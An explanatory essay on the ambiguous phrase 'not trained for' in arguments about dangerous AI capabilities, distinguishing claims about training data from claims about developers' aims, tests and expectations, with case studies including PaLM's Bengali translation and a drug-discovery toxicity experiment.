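# What "not trained for" means in arguments about dangerous AI capabilities

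## The phrase "not trained for" and the safety argument that uses it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, after training on a very large body of writing. Researchers who study the risks of these models often worry that the models gain dangerous capabilities that nobody trained them for, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or designing weapons. This worry has shaped proposals for testing and regulating the models. But "not trained for" has more than one meaning, and the differences matter when we look at what training consists of.

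### How training works

A model starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to make the function more likely to turn a given input into the desired output. Programmers don't enter facts by hand, such as the fact that apples grow on trees. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, they specify how the network learns from data and find out afterwards what it can do.

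The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the text itself supplies the right answers. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then raises the probability of the token that does come next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) recounts that, before this method took over, the cost of labelling examples by hand limited how much a model could gain from pretraining. Raw text needs no labels. Developers often use prediction only as a way to get a model they can adapt to other work, but predicting text well takes some grasp of its subject matter. For example, a model that reliably continues "the melting point of lead is" with the correct figure has in some sense learned that figure.

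Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they further adjust its parameters using a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. This can change the model's behavior well beyond what the examples cover. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) describes work in which models fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions then responded appropriately to instructions for tasks outside the mixture.

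In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't need a good answer to copy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) says that this stage, together with a search for better answers at the time of use, separates the newer "reasoning" models from their predecessors. Rewards can also teach capabilities that their designers didn't specify. For example, a model rewarded for solving hard programming puzzles may get better at planning too, even if this stage includes no text about planning. A "training signal" is anything in the training data or the rewards that pushes a model towards a capability, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

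### Four meanings

Suppose a publisher trains a model to answer letters from customers. The pretraining text includes the publisher's back catalogue, which happens to contain forty chemistry textbooks. A year after release, a schoolteacher gives the model the national chemistry exam, which nobody at the publisher had in mind, and the model passes.

Someone who says that the publisher did not train the model for the exam may mean that the model never received labelled examples of the task, such as past papers with marked answers. This is close to an older sense of "training for" a task, from when developers built a system for a task by collecting examples of it. The statement is not very informative, because much the same is true of a great deal of what a pretrained model can do. It is also imprecise, because a textbook with exercises after each chapter and solutions at the back is effectively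 a set of labelled examples.

A far stronger claim is that no passage or reward in the training could have taught the model any chemistry. That claim is plainly false for the publisher's model.

The speaker may instead mean that nobody intended to make the model good at chemistry. The publisher wanted polite and accurate letters, and it included the catalogue, with its textbooks, because more text tends to make a better model.

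The phrase may also mean that nobody tested for the capability or expected it. Someone can do either without the other. An engineer who had looked through the catalogue of training data might have guessed that the model knew some chemistry but never checked. A colleague might have given the model an easy chemistry quiz, seen a middling score, and thought no more about it.

These things vary independently. The publisher could have added the textbooks to make a chemistry tutor, in which case it would have intended the capability but still supplied no past papers. Or its staff could have set the exam as a routine check before release, and so tested for a capability they never aimed at.

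For arguments about safety the division that matters most is between claims about the data and claims about people. On the data reading, "not trained for" means that the training signal for the capability was absent. On the developer reading, it means that the developers did not target, test for or anticipate the capability, and those verbs need fixed senses:

- Developers target a capability when they choose data, tasks or rewards in order to produce it.
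- They test for it when they measure it with a test able to reveal it at a dangerous level, so the easy quiz would not count.
- They anticipate it when they expect it, at about that level, before they measure it.

A lack of labelled examples fits neither reading, because it concerns only the form of the training material, not what the material contained or what anyone intended. In the chemistry exam case, the data reading is false and the developer reading is true.

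### The argument for concern

Two papers from 2023, by overlapping groups of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, set out the safety argument at length. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argue that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue for rules that would make developers do so, and give the underlying difficulty a name, the "unexpected capabilities problem". Neither group numbers its premises, but the shared argument runs roughly like this:

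1. Developers train general-purpose models on broad data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and the models come out with many capabilities that nobody picked one by one.
2. Some of these capabilities may be dangerous, and a developer can produce a dangerous one without seeking it.
3. Developers cannot reliably predict which capabilities a new model will have.
4. Developers cannot test for everything, so their tests may miss a dangerous capability.
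5. Therefore a developer may train and release a model with a dangerous capability that the developer does not know about.

Both papers therefore recommend that developers look for dangerous capabilities before release and keep looking afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues would start earlier, by testing weaker models that might give warning before a large training run begins.

The premise about testing is the hardest to dispute. Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible because there are so many tasks a general-purpose model might do well. What a model can do also changes after release, as users fine-tune it, connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting a model to work through a problem step by step could considerably improve its performance. Its parameters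 had not changed during those months, so the model could already do this before people knew it.

How well anyone can predict a model's capabilities is less settled. Anderljung and colleagues grant that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. But as evidence that capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, they cite particular skills that had improved suddenly in several models, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. CSET describes a series of forecasting competitions in which forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but did much better with their forecasts for 2023.

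The premises concern what developers seek, predict and check. Shevlane and colleagues write of harmful capabilities that developers "did not intend" and of new ones "often unforeseen by their developers", and a model could fit both descriptions however much relevant material it was trained on. Anderljung and colleagues are more explicit when they say which systems their proposals exclude. One example is a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules, and which produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They would leave such models to more targeted regulation because the harms are intended or at least foreseen, which they say also makes liability easier to impose. Training data does help to draw the boundary, since their proposals cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. But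 their reason for handling dangerous narrow models separately is that the developer intended or foresaw the harm.

### Two claims in one phrase

Other writers combine the two kinds of claim. Bommasani and colleagues describe in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take up a new task from a description in the prompt with no change to its parameters, as an emergent property that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". "Anticipated" is about people's expectations, but "specifically trained for" could be about people's intentions (nobody set out to produce the ability) or about the training itself (no part of it consisted of lessons in learning from prompts). A hurried reader may take the sentence to mean that nothing in the training text could have taught in-context learning, which is a stronger claim than the sentence makes. Ordinary writing is full of glossaries, verb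 tables and numbered exercises in which each entry follows the pattern of the ones before. Training a model to predict such pages may well reward it for picking up a pattern from the text it is given.

Wei and colleagues go further and infer that tasks are unpredictable from the fact that they were not explicitly trained for. They write that the tasks a model can do after seeing a few examples in the prompt are unpredictable in the sense that pretraining did not explicitly include them, and that the full range of such tasks is probably unknown. But success at a task can be predictable even if the data did not explicitly include it. The publisher's catalogue contained no national exam, but anyone who had read the list of titles could have made a fair guess at the result. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) is unusual in splitting the phrase into separate definitions.

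### The reassuring argument

The same words can also serve to reassure: we did not train it on that, so it cannot do it. This is one form of what safety researchers might call an inability argument, a case that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. In numbered form:

1. A model can do only what its training signal has taught it.
2. The training of this model contained no signal for the dangerous capability.
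3. Therefore this model does not have the dangerous capability.

CSET points out that tests can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because a tester who fails to bring the capability out may have used the wrong prompt. An argument from the training data is attractive because, if it worked, it could show that the capability is absent.

The opening premise has some merit. Rogers and Luccioni make a similar claim, that computation can take language models only as far as their data allows, though they draw no conclusion about safety. But the national exam may contain a question that appears in none of the forty textbooks, and the model may answer it by combining a chapter on acids with a chapter on reaction rates. To rule out such cases, "no signal" would have to mean no signal for the parts either, which is hard to establish for a very large collection of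 text.

The more common danger is probably switching between the two readings. The reassuring argument needs the data reading, but developers usually know first-hand what they intended, so their claim is usually "we did not set out to teach it that". If the publisher had said that its model could not pass a chemistry exam because it had trained the model to write letters, the teacher would have proved it wrong in an afternoon. The argument for concern depends on such cases, in which a model has a capability that its developers never aimed at. Anyone who accepts that argument cannot infer a model's limits from its developers' purposes.

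### Emergence and scale

Much of the research literature discusses unexpected capabilities as "emergence", a word that also has two uses. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) finds it applied both to sudden jumps in performance as models grow and to capacities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. The jumps have received most of the attention. Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The standard example is three-digit addition. Berti and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

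In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that such jumps can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer earns credit only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, which is a simplification, the score is about *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

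Wei and colleagues had already conceded that such metrics can hide gradual gains, but doubted that this was the whole explanation. The dispute is still open, and Berti and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. They found that, near the jump, the runs split into successes and failures even under continuous scoring, although the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Sun and Wang (2025) reanalysed leaderboard results for thousands of models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of them.

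Settling this will not show which reading of "not trained for" is true of a given capability. If the publisher had trained three sizes of model on the same catalogue and only the largest had passed the exam, the pass would have been emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, even though all three models had the same forty textbooks. The publisher might have been working towards that pass for years, or might never have thought of it. Giving partial credit could reveal gradual improvement instead of a jump, but it would not change what the models were trained on or what the publisher intended. Gradual improvement does make a capability easier to anticipate, but only for people who are already measuring it, and the publisher's staff would first have had to think of giving their smaller models a chemistry exam.

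## Why the argument needs a claim about developers

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, examine five common claims about large language models, the last of which is that the models have "emergent properties". They find researchers using the term in at least four ways. Two of these concern scale, and another covers whatever a model has learned from its pretraining data, which they suggest people could simply call learned properties. The remaining use is for a property that a model shows without explicit training for it. Rogers and Luccioni notice that this can mean two quite different things:

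- Under their Definition 3.5, a property is emergent if the model had no exposure to training data for it.
- Under their Definition 3.6, a property is emergent even if the model did receive explicit training for it, as long as the developers were unaware of it.

Definition 3.5 is the data reading of "not trained for", and Definition 3.6 is close to the developer reading. Rogers and Luccioni are dismissive of both.

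### Two verdicts

Showing that a property is emergent under Definition 3.5 requires showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's answers. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model whose developer keeps the data secret. Rogers and Luccioni call emergent properties in this sense "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)" and say that nobody can do it for open models either, because researchers lack a method for relating the amount and kind of evidence in the training text to a particular output.

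Even a brand-new test may not solve the problem, because its questions can closely resemble something in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite Lewis and colleagues (2021), who found near-duplicates in the training data for about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks. Those training sets were very small compared with a pretraining collection. Some of the relevant text may also never have been public. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on what people sent to GPT-3 through its API, including researchers' trickiest test cases.

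Rogers (2025) repeats the point in a set of lecture slides, saying that there is still no method for analysing the supporting evidence beyond obvious memorization. She also asks what "no exposure" would have to mean. For example, she asks whether we should call a model's ability to translate French emergent if its training text contained no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French at all. A stricter condition would make the ability more remarkable, but any large collection of web text would be less likely to meet it.

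Definition 3.6, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. If a property counts as emergent whenever developers did not know about the relevant data, then, as Rogers and Luccioni put it, training a model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". In their example, ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many were illegal. We would expect this from a model trained on web text, because the web holds a vast number of chess transcripts.

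Both verdicts seem fair as answers to Rogers and Luccioni's question of whether language models do things that their data cannot explain. Many of their colleagues understand emergence the same way. Rogers's slides present a survey of 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing. Most equated emergence with generalization, and most did not believe that language models have emergent properties.

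### From generalization to safety

This scepticism can easily spread to arguments about danger. In the abstract of her talk *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers mentions the idea that some of these properties are dangerous enough to threaten humanity. She replies that if emergent properties are a kind of generalization beyond the training data, nobody has established that there are any. Someone who accepts this might conclude that the worry about unexpected dangerous capabilities has no basis either.

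But that worry never depended on the model generalizing beyond its data. Suppose a model can find security flaws in software because its pretraining text included public write-ups of such flaws. Like the chess example, this is not a notable case of generalization. But if the developers haven't noticed the capability, they will release the model without restricting who can use it, monitoring for misuse or warning the people who maintain the software. An attacker can use the model just as well whether it worked out the method itself or learned it from a blog post. Developers can choose safeguards for a particular capability only if they know or suspect that the model has it. CSET similarly warns that unpredictable advances may bring threats before anyone has put adequate mitigations in place.

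So Definition 3.6 is a weak claim about what models can do with their data, and roughly the one the safety argument needs. Rogers and Luccioni come close to this view in a complaint about what developers know. They worry that the claims they criticise, about robustness and emergent properties, encourage engineers to think that they either cannot or need not specify when a given model is safe to use, so that developers release models without good evidence about how they will perform.

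The definition needs revising before it can serve this purpose. As worded, the developers are unaware of "it", which could mean the property or the training. The chess example suggests the training, and in her later slides Rogers offers a version in which developers do not know whether they explicitly trained the model for the property. For safety, what matters is whether they know about the capability. If the publisher's staff gave their customer-service model a chemistry exam and saw it pass, they could restrict the model even if they never found out about the forty textbooks in its training data. If they had the list of textbooks on file but never thought to set an exam, they would know about the training signal without knowing about the capability.

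### An example with invented numbers

A small model shows how the two readings enter into risk. Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways things could turn out, weighted by how likely each one is. For a single dangerous capability we can write it as:

expected harm = P(capability) × [P(found) × 10 + P(missed) × 100]

Here P(capability) is the probability that the model has the capability. P(found) is the probability that the developers find it before release if the model has it, and P(missed) is 1 − P(found). The harm is 10 units if they find it, since safeguards are imperfect, and 100 units if they miss it. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration.

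| What the developers do | P(capability) | P(found) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test well | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Test poorly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Audit the data, test poorly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Audit the data, then almost stop testing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Audit the data, test well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The data reading concerns P(capability). Suppose the developers audit the training data and either find no signal for the capability or remove what they find, lowering P(capability) from 0.3 to 0.1. If their testing stays the same, expected harm falls by two-thirds. The audit is therefore useful even if nobody can prove that the signal is missing, as long as it makes the capability less likely.

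The developer reading bears on P(found). When the data is left unchanged, developers who find the capability half the time face almost three times the expected harm of developers who find it nine times in ten, even though the model is the same in both rows.

If a clean audit makes developers feel safe enough to nearly stop testing, and their detection rate falls to 10%, expected harm is 9.1. For the poor testers this is still lower than the original 16.5, though they lose about a third of the audit's benefit. For the good testers it is higher than the 5.7 they would have had by leaving the data alone and continuing to test. With these numbers, developers whose detection rate was above about 77% before the audit end up worse off if that rate then falls to 10%.

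I would not put weight on the particular figures, but the model probably makes audits look more useful than they are, because P(found) falls in it only if people put in less effort. An audit will tend to deal with capabilities that come from obvious documents. The remaining capabilities are more likely to be ones the AI model put together from scattered material. Testers who decide what to look for by thinking about what is in the data may well miss these, so P(found) could drop after an audit even if everyone works as hard as before.

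### A signal that the developers put there themselves

In the publisher example, the developers overlooked some of their data. A real case from drug discovery shows that developers can also overlook a danger when they know the training signal well because they chose it. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looked for new medicines using AI software that proposed molecules and penalised those likely to be toxic. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to talk about how people could misuse such tools. To prepare, its researchers reversed the penalty so that the software rewarded toxicity. Within hours it had generated the 40,000 candidates that Anderljung and colleagues mention in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

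On the data reading, it would be plainly false to say that nobody had trained this system on toxicity. To penalise toxic molecules, the program needed a way to score how toxic they were, and the company had built one in for good medical reasons. But the researchers had not seen what else the scoring made possible. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, adding that they had spent decades using computers and AI to improve human health.

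The case also shows how much the data reading depends on what one looks for. The training data did not include the chemical weapons that the software later generated, so an auditor who searched for them would have found nothing and might have reported that the dangerous signal was absent. But the data did contain a general signal for toxicity, which was enough for the software to generate them.

Anderljung and colleagues describe the harm as intended or foreseen. That fits the exercise itself, because by then the researchers were looking for toxic molecules. It does not fit the period before the invitation arrived, when the company already had the means to find such molecules but did not know it. If someone had asked the company then whether its work carried a weapons risk, it would have sincerely but wrongly said no.

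This case supports only limited conclusions. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the exercise showed only that the software could propose candidates. The system was also narrow, and somebody had to change what it rewarded before it did anything alarming, whereas a user of a general-purpose model may only have to ask. And a single case, which became well known because it was so striking, is little evidence of how often developers miss such things. It does show that the two readings can differ completely, because developers can fail to notice a danger even when the signal is in plain view.

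### Not targeted, not tested, not anticipated

Developers' ignorance has several components, which do not matter equally. The drug company had set out to predict toxicity, but not to design toxic molecules. Before the invitation, it had neither tested for that capability nor anticipated it.

Whether developers targeted a capability probably matters least. People who set out to produce something usually check whether they have succeeded, so developers' aims are a rough guide to what they know. But the protection comes from the checking. If the publisher never wanted a model that could do chemistry but gives it the exam anyway, the publisher knows what the model can do. Developers can also target a capability and still be surprised by its level. The publisher might build a chemistry tutor for schoolchildren, confirm that it can balance equations, and release it without finding out that it could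 also help with graduate research.

Anticipation matters more, partly because it can help before there is a model to test. Developers who expect a capability can tighten security around the training run, arrange for specialists to examine the model, or decide not to train it yet. Anticipation also determines which tests people run. CSET notes that nobody can predict a capability that they did not think to measure, and Rogers and Luccioni give an example. Defenders of emergence had pointed out that researchers could predict some results for large models from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but could not predict others even from models trained with half of it. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the predictable results came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers had known in advance which evaluation they were predicting and had optimised for predictability. The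 unpredictable results came from the BIG-Bench tests, which nobody had planned for in this way.

Testing matters most, though. A good test can reveal a capability that nobody wanted or expected, or show that an expected capability has not appeared. In the formula above, P(found) measures testing most directly, and aims and expectations affect it mainly by making a test more or less likely. Developers who expect a capability but don't test for it have to guess its level, and safeguards that suit a model with a beginner's knowledge of chemistry may be useless for one with an expert's.

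In the drug discovery case, the researchers began with a thought experiment, which told them little by itself, and they learned that the idea worked by running the software. There is still good reason to rank anticipation a close second to testing, because the test took hours and the company could have run it at any time if somebody had asked the question.

The two are also harder to separate when tests take a long time. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The experiment measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The models of the time did not seem to help. But by CSET's account, it took almost a year after the release of GPT-4 to develop and run the trials. If the models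 had helped, the public would have had a dangerous model for most of that year before anyone measured the danger. People can run hundreds of quick tests in the hope of finding something, but nobody will start a study like RAND's unless they already suspect the capability, and they have to suspect it early to get results before release.

### Emergence as surprise

The idea of defining emergence by what people know is older than language models. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for use in artificial life, a field whose researchers build programs and robots that behave in lifelike ways. They were tired of colleagues calling any unexpected result emergent and leaving it unexplained. Under their test, a system shows emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

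1. *Design*: a designer has built the system by describing how its parts interact locally, in one language.
2. *Observation*: an observer who fully understands the design describes what the whole system does, in a different language.
3. *Surprise*: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their cases is a 1987 program that simulates a flock of birds. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, steer in their average direction, and move towards their average position. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side, though no rule mentions flocks or obstacles. Another case is a robot with one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, which together make it travel alongside walls. The birds as they first appeared pass Ronald and colleagues' test, but the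 robot fails because an observer who knows its two behaviours can readily work out their combined effect.

Ronald and colleagues add that the birds could now be said to fail too, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that it no longer surprised anyone. The same program can therefore count as emergent in one decade and not in the next, and they accept that the judgment depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

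This resembles the developer reading in that both depend on people, but their observer knows the design completely and is surprised anyway. The developers of a language model know its training procedure but have not read its training data, which is far too large to read. Some of the developers' surprises, like the chess, come from not knowing what is in the data, and reading the right file would prevent them. Others would remain even with a perfect index of the data, because it is hard to predict what a model will learn from it. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt may be an example, since a list of everything in its training text would not obviously have led anyone to expect it. Auditing the data helps only with the first kind of surprise, while testing can help with both.

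Surprise is also a weak guide to danger because it wears off. Ronald and colleagues treat this as a useful feature and ask how quickly the effect fades once the observer has thought about it. But a model that can break into computer systems is no safer once its developers have got used to the idea. Surprise can be evidence that somebody failed to anticipate something, but it is good evidence only if they wrote down what they expected, since it is easy to believe afterwards that you predicted a result. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who see emergence as a departure from expectation should record their expectations beforehand.

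Ronald and Sipper (2001) later drew a practical rule from the test in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, which contrasts two imaginary machines. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor, and its engineer can predict everything it does. The other is a cleaning robot whose behaviour comes from simulated evolution. It picks up 72% of the rubbish and delights the client, but its engineer can only partly describe how it works and make educated guesses about the rest. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expected the robot to do something inexplicable that worked. They use "surprising surprise" for the kind of surprise that leaves people utterly taken aback.

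For ordinary engineering, they would ask for minimal testing before launch, because well-understood theory shows where a design will hold up. If a product uses any emergent technology, they think its testing should be stringently reviewed before anyone approves it. They support this with anecdotes and invented scenarios, so it is an argument rather than a finding. But their case for more testing is based on what engineers understand, and it doesn't require a claim that the robot's training lacked the relevant signal.

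### Whose ignorance?

A natural objection is that ignorance is relative to a person. A capability that surprises one developer may already be familiar to another, and it seems odd for a model's danger to depend on who is looking at it.

The drug discovery case supports the first part of the objection. Urbina, one of the researchers involved, told Chemistry World that the team could find no guidelines or commentary on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry. He contrasted this with papers on new language models, some of which discussed misuse for more than a page and a half. The conference organisers already had misuse in mind, since they asked for a talk about it. So the possibility had not occurred to one company and was little discussed in its field, while some arms control specialists were already considering it.

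Some people may know about a capability while others don't, so I think we should say whose ignorance we mean. The people who matter most are those who decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. Knowledge held by anyone else reduces the risk only if it reaches them or someone else who can act on it, and it increases the risk if it reaches an attacker first. "Nobody anticipated this" is usually too vague to assess, but records could confirm or refute the claim that the people who approved the release had no test result for this capability on the day they approved it.

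The data reading has the advantage of being the same for everyone, because what a training collection contains does not depend on who has read it. But if nobody can reliably establish that a signal is absent, people will in practice argue over estimates of the data, which also vary from person to person.

Developers can also choose to remain ignorant. If rules or courts treat unforeseen harm more leniently than foreseen harm, a company has a reason not to look for risks. When assigning responsibility for harm, it would be better to judge developers by what they did to find out about the risks than by what they knew.

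### Capabilities that developers know about

Known capabilities are also dangerous. Developers may find that a model can help with an attack and release it anyway, either because they wrongly judge their safeguards to be good enough or because a competitor is about to release a model. The argument about ignorance doesn't cover these cases.

The formula partly accounts for this, since it sets the harm from a capability that developers have found at 10 rather than zero. For developers who test well, known capabilities account for 2.7 of the 5.7 units of expected harm. If poor safeguards raised the harm from a found capability from 10 to 60, their total would rise to 19.2, which is more than the 16.5 for developers who miss the capability half the time but respond well when they find it. If developers did nothing after finding a capability, it would do as much harm as one they had missed, and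 testing would not reduce the expected harm.

So knowledge of a dangerous capability is valuable to the extent that developers act on it. Ignorance is one of several causes of harm, and it should be treated separately because the remedies differ. More testing will do little about a danger that developers have already measured and decided to accept, while better safeguards against the capabilities they have already identified may do nothing about one that nobody has identified.

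## What audits of training data show

Rogers and Luccioni want proof that nothing in the training data taught a capability, which nobody can yet provide. Disproving such a claim is much easier, because finding one source in the data is enough. Researchers with access to training data have searched it for the sources of several abilities that people had called untrained.

### Bengali

In 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that "they weren't expected to have". Its example, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, was a Google program that had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". That sounds like a claim about the training data, whereas the earlier phrase is about what people expected.

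BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and reported a reply from Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. She pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM was pretrained on 780 billion tokens, so that share would be about 200 million tokens. A Google spokesman answered that the company had never denied this. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a more specific claim on stage the year before, saying that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

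Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, went through PaLM's training data looking for such sentences in 44 languages. Two of the three worked at Google. Their method had four steps:

1. They divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document.
2. They ran a program that labels every token with its language. A passage counted as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in another language.
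3. They split the bilingual passages into sentences and used a second program to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers in any language. They then paired each sentence in the passage's less common language with its closest match in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough.
4. They discarded doubtful pairs, such as those of very different lengths.

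Researchers manually checked 100 English–French bilingual passages from the training data and found five errors. About a fifth of the passages contained real translations. In others, people switched languages mid-conversation, or unrelated French and English text appeared on the same web page.

Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated pair. The team still counted over 30 million pairs, although their table of individual languages adds up to about 28 million. They found 43,046 pairs for Bengali, so Pichai's claim was wrong. These counts are minimums, because the team did not count translated words and phrases or any pair of languages that did not include English.

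The pairs were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained one from scratch on 3.3 million of the French pairs, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

But PaLM might have learned to translate mostly from something other than this material. To test that, the team trained small models on a sample of the same data, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it each time to keep the total the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

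| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Without any non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The translations made up about 0.5% of the sample, yet the smaller model lost more than half its score without them. The larger model lost much less, and could still translate after the team had removed all the foreign text they could detect. The team suggests that their tools missed some of this text, and that larger models are better at using similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

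These experiments are weak evidence about Bengali. Even the larger model, trained on the full data, scored only 2.6 on the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, so it had almost no ability to lose. PaLM is also more than 60 times the size of that model, and the trend in the table suggests that bigger models depend less on ready-made translations.

The claim that PaLM was "not trained" is false on the data reading, because its training data included both Bengali text and translations of it. The claim is only partly true on the developer reading. Google does not seem to have targeted translation, since Briakou and colleagues describe the translated text as unintentional. But they also cite published tests of PaLM's translation from 2022 and of GPT-3's from 2020, so some researchers had already tested and expected this skill by the time of the broadcast.

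Some of those tests did underestimate PaLM's ability to translate. The usual prompt named the two languages in English, and PaLM often responded in the wrong language. When Briakou and colleagues wrote each language's name in that language instead, PaLM's score for translating into Bengali rose from 27.8 to 43.5 on another 100-point scale. They got the idea from the audit, which had found translations labeled this way. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples.

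### Foreign text in "English" data

Google meant PaLM to learn many languages, but *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) studied models generally presented as English-only. Other researchers had found these models surprisingly good at languages they had supposedly not been trained on.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language classifier over six popular "English" collections, line by line, and read 200 of the flagged lines from each. They estimated that each collection held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. The C4 collection still contained non-English text after its creators had used a classifier to filter it out.

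Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models on more than 50 languages. For RoBERTa, a 2019 model, the amount of training text in a language was a fairly good predictor of how well the model could label parts of speech in it, with a correlation of up to 0.67. A language's similarity to English was a weaker predictor. For T5, which Google trained on C4, the correlation between the amount of text and performance was only 0.13. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attributed this partly to T5's vocabulary, which replaces many characters from other alphabets with a blank marker. They did not retrain any model on purely English text, which they thought nearly impossible to obtain, so their evidence that the non-English text caused the ability is weaker than Briakou and colleagues' evidence for translation.

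The data reading is false here too. The developer reading looks true as far as aims go, most clearly for C4, whose creators had tried to keep foreign text out. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also mention a group who noticed foreign text in their own collection but did not anticipate its effect, because they assumed there was too little of it to matter.

### GPT-3 and code

In early experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that it could write simple programs from short descriptions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call this exciting because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". Outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training data the way Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's, so the evidence about where this ability came from is indirect.

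Much of the evidence comes from comparing models. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand because public code on GitHub already included solutions to many existing ones. With one attempt per problem, GPT models solved almost none. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI whose training data was 8% GitHub code, solved about 11%. Codex, which OpenAI made by training a GPT model further on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8%. Starting from a GPT model sped up Codex's training but gave no better results than training from scratch, so general skill with language apparently added little once there was enough code to learn from.

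None of this shows where GPT-3's modest skill came from, and the models differed in more than their data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), citing earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues, attributes the skill to programs in the training data that came with descriptions of what they should do. That is easy to believe, since programming tutorials and forums are full of such programs. The data reading is therefore almost certainly false, though no outsider has checked.

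The developer reading seems true of GPT-3, because OpenAI's researchers discovered that it could write code after they had built it. It is false of Codex, which they built to write code. GPT-3 could write simple programs but solved almost none of the 164 problems, which illustrates CSET's point that a poor result cannot show that a capability is absent.

### Which documents influenced an answer

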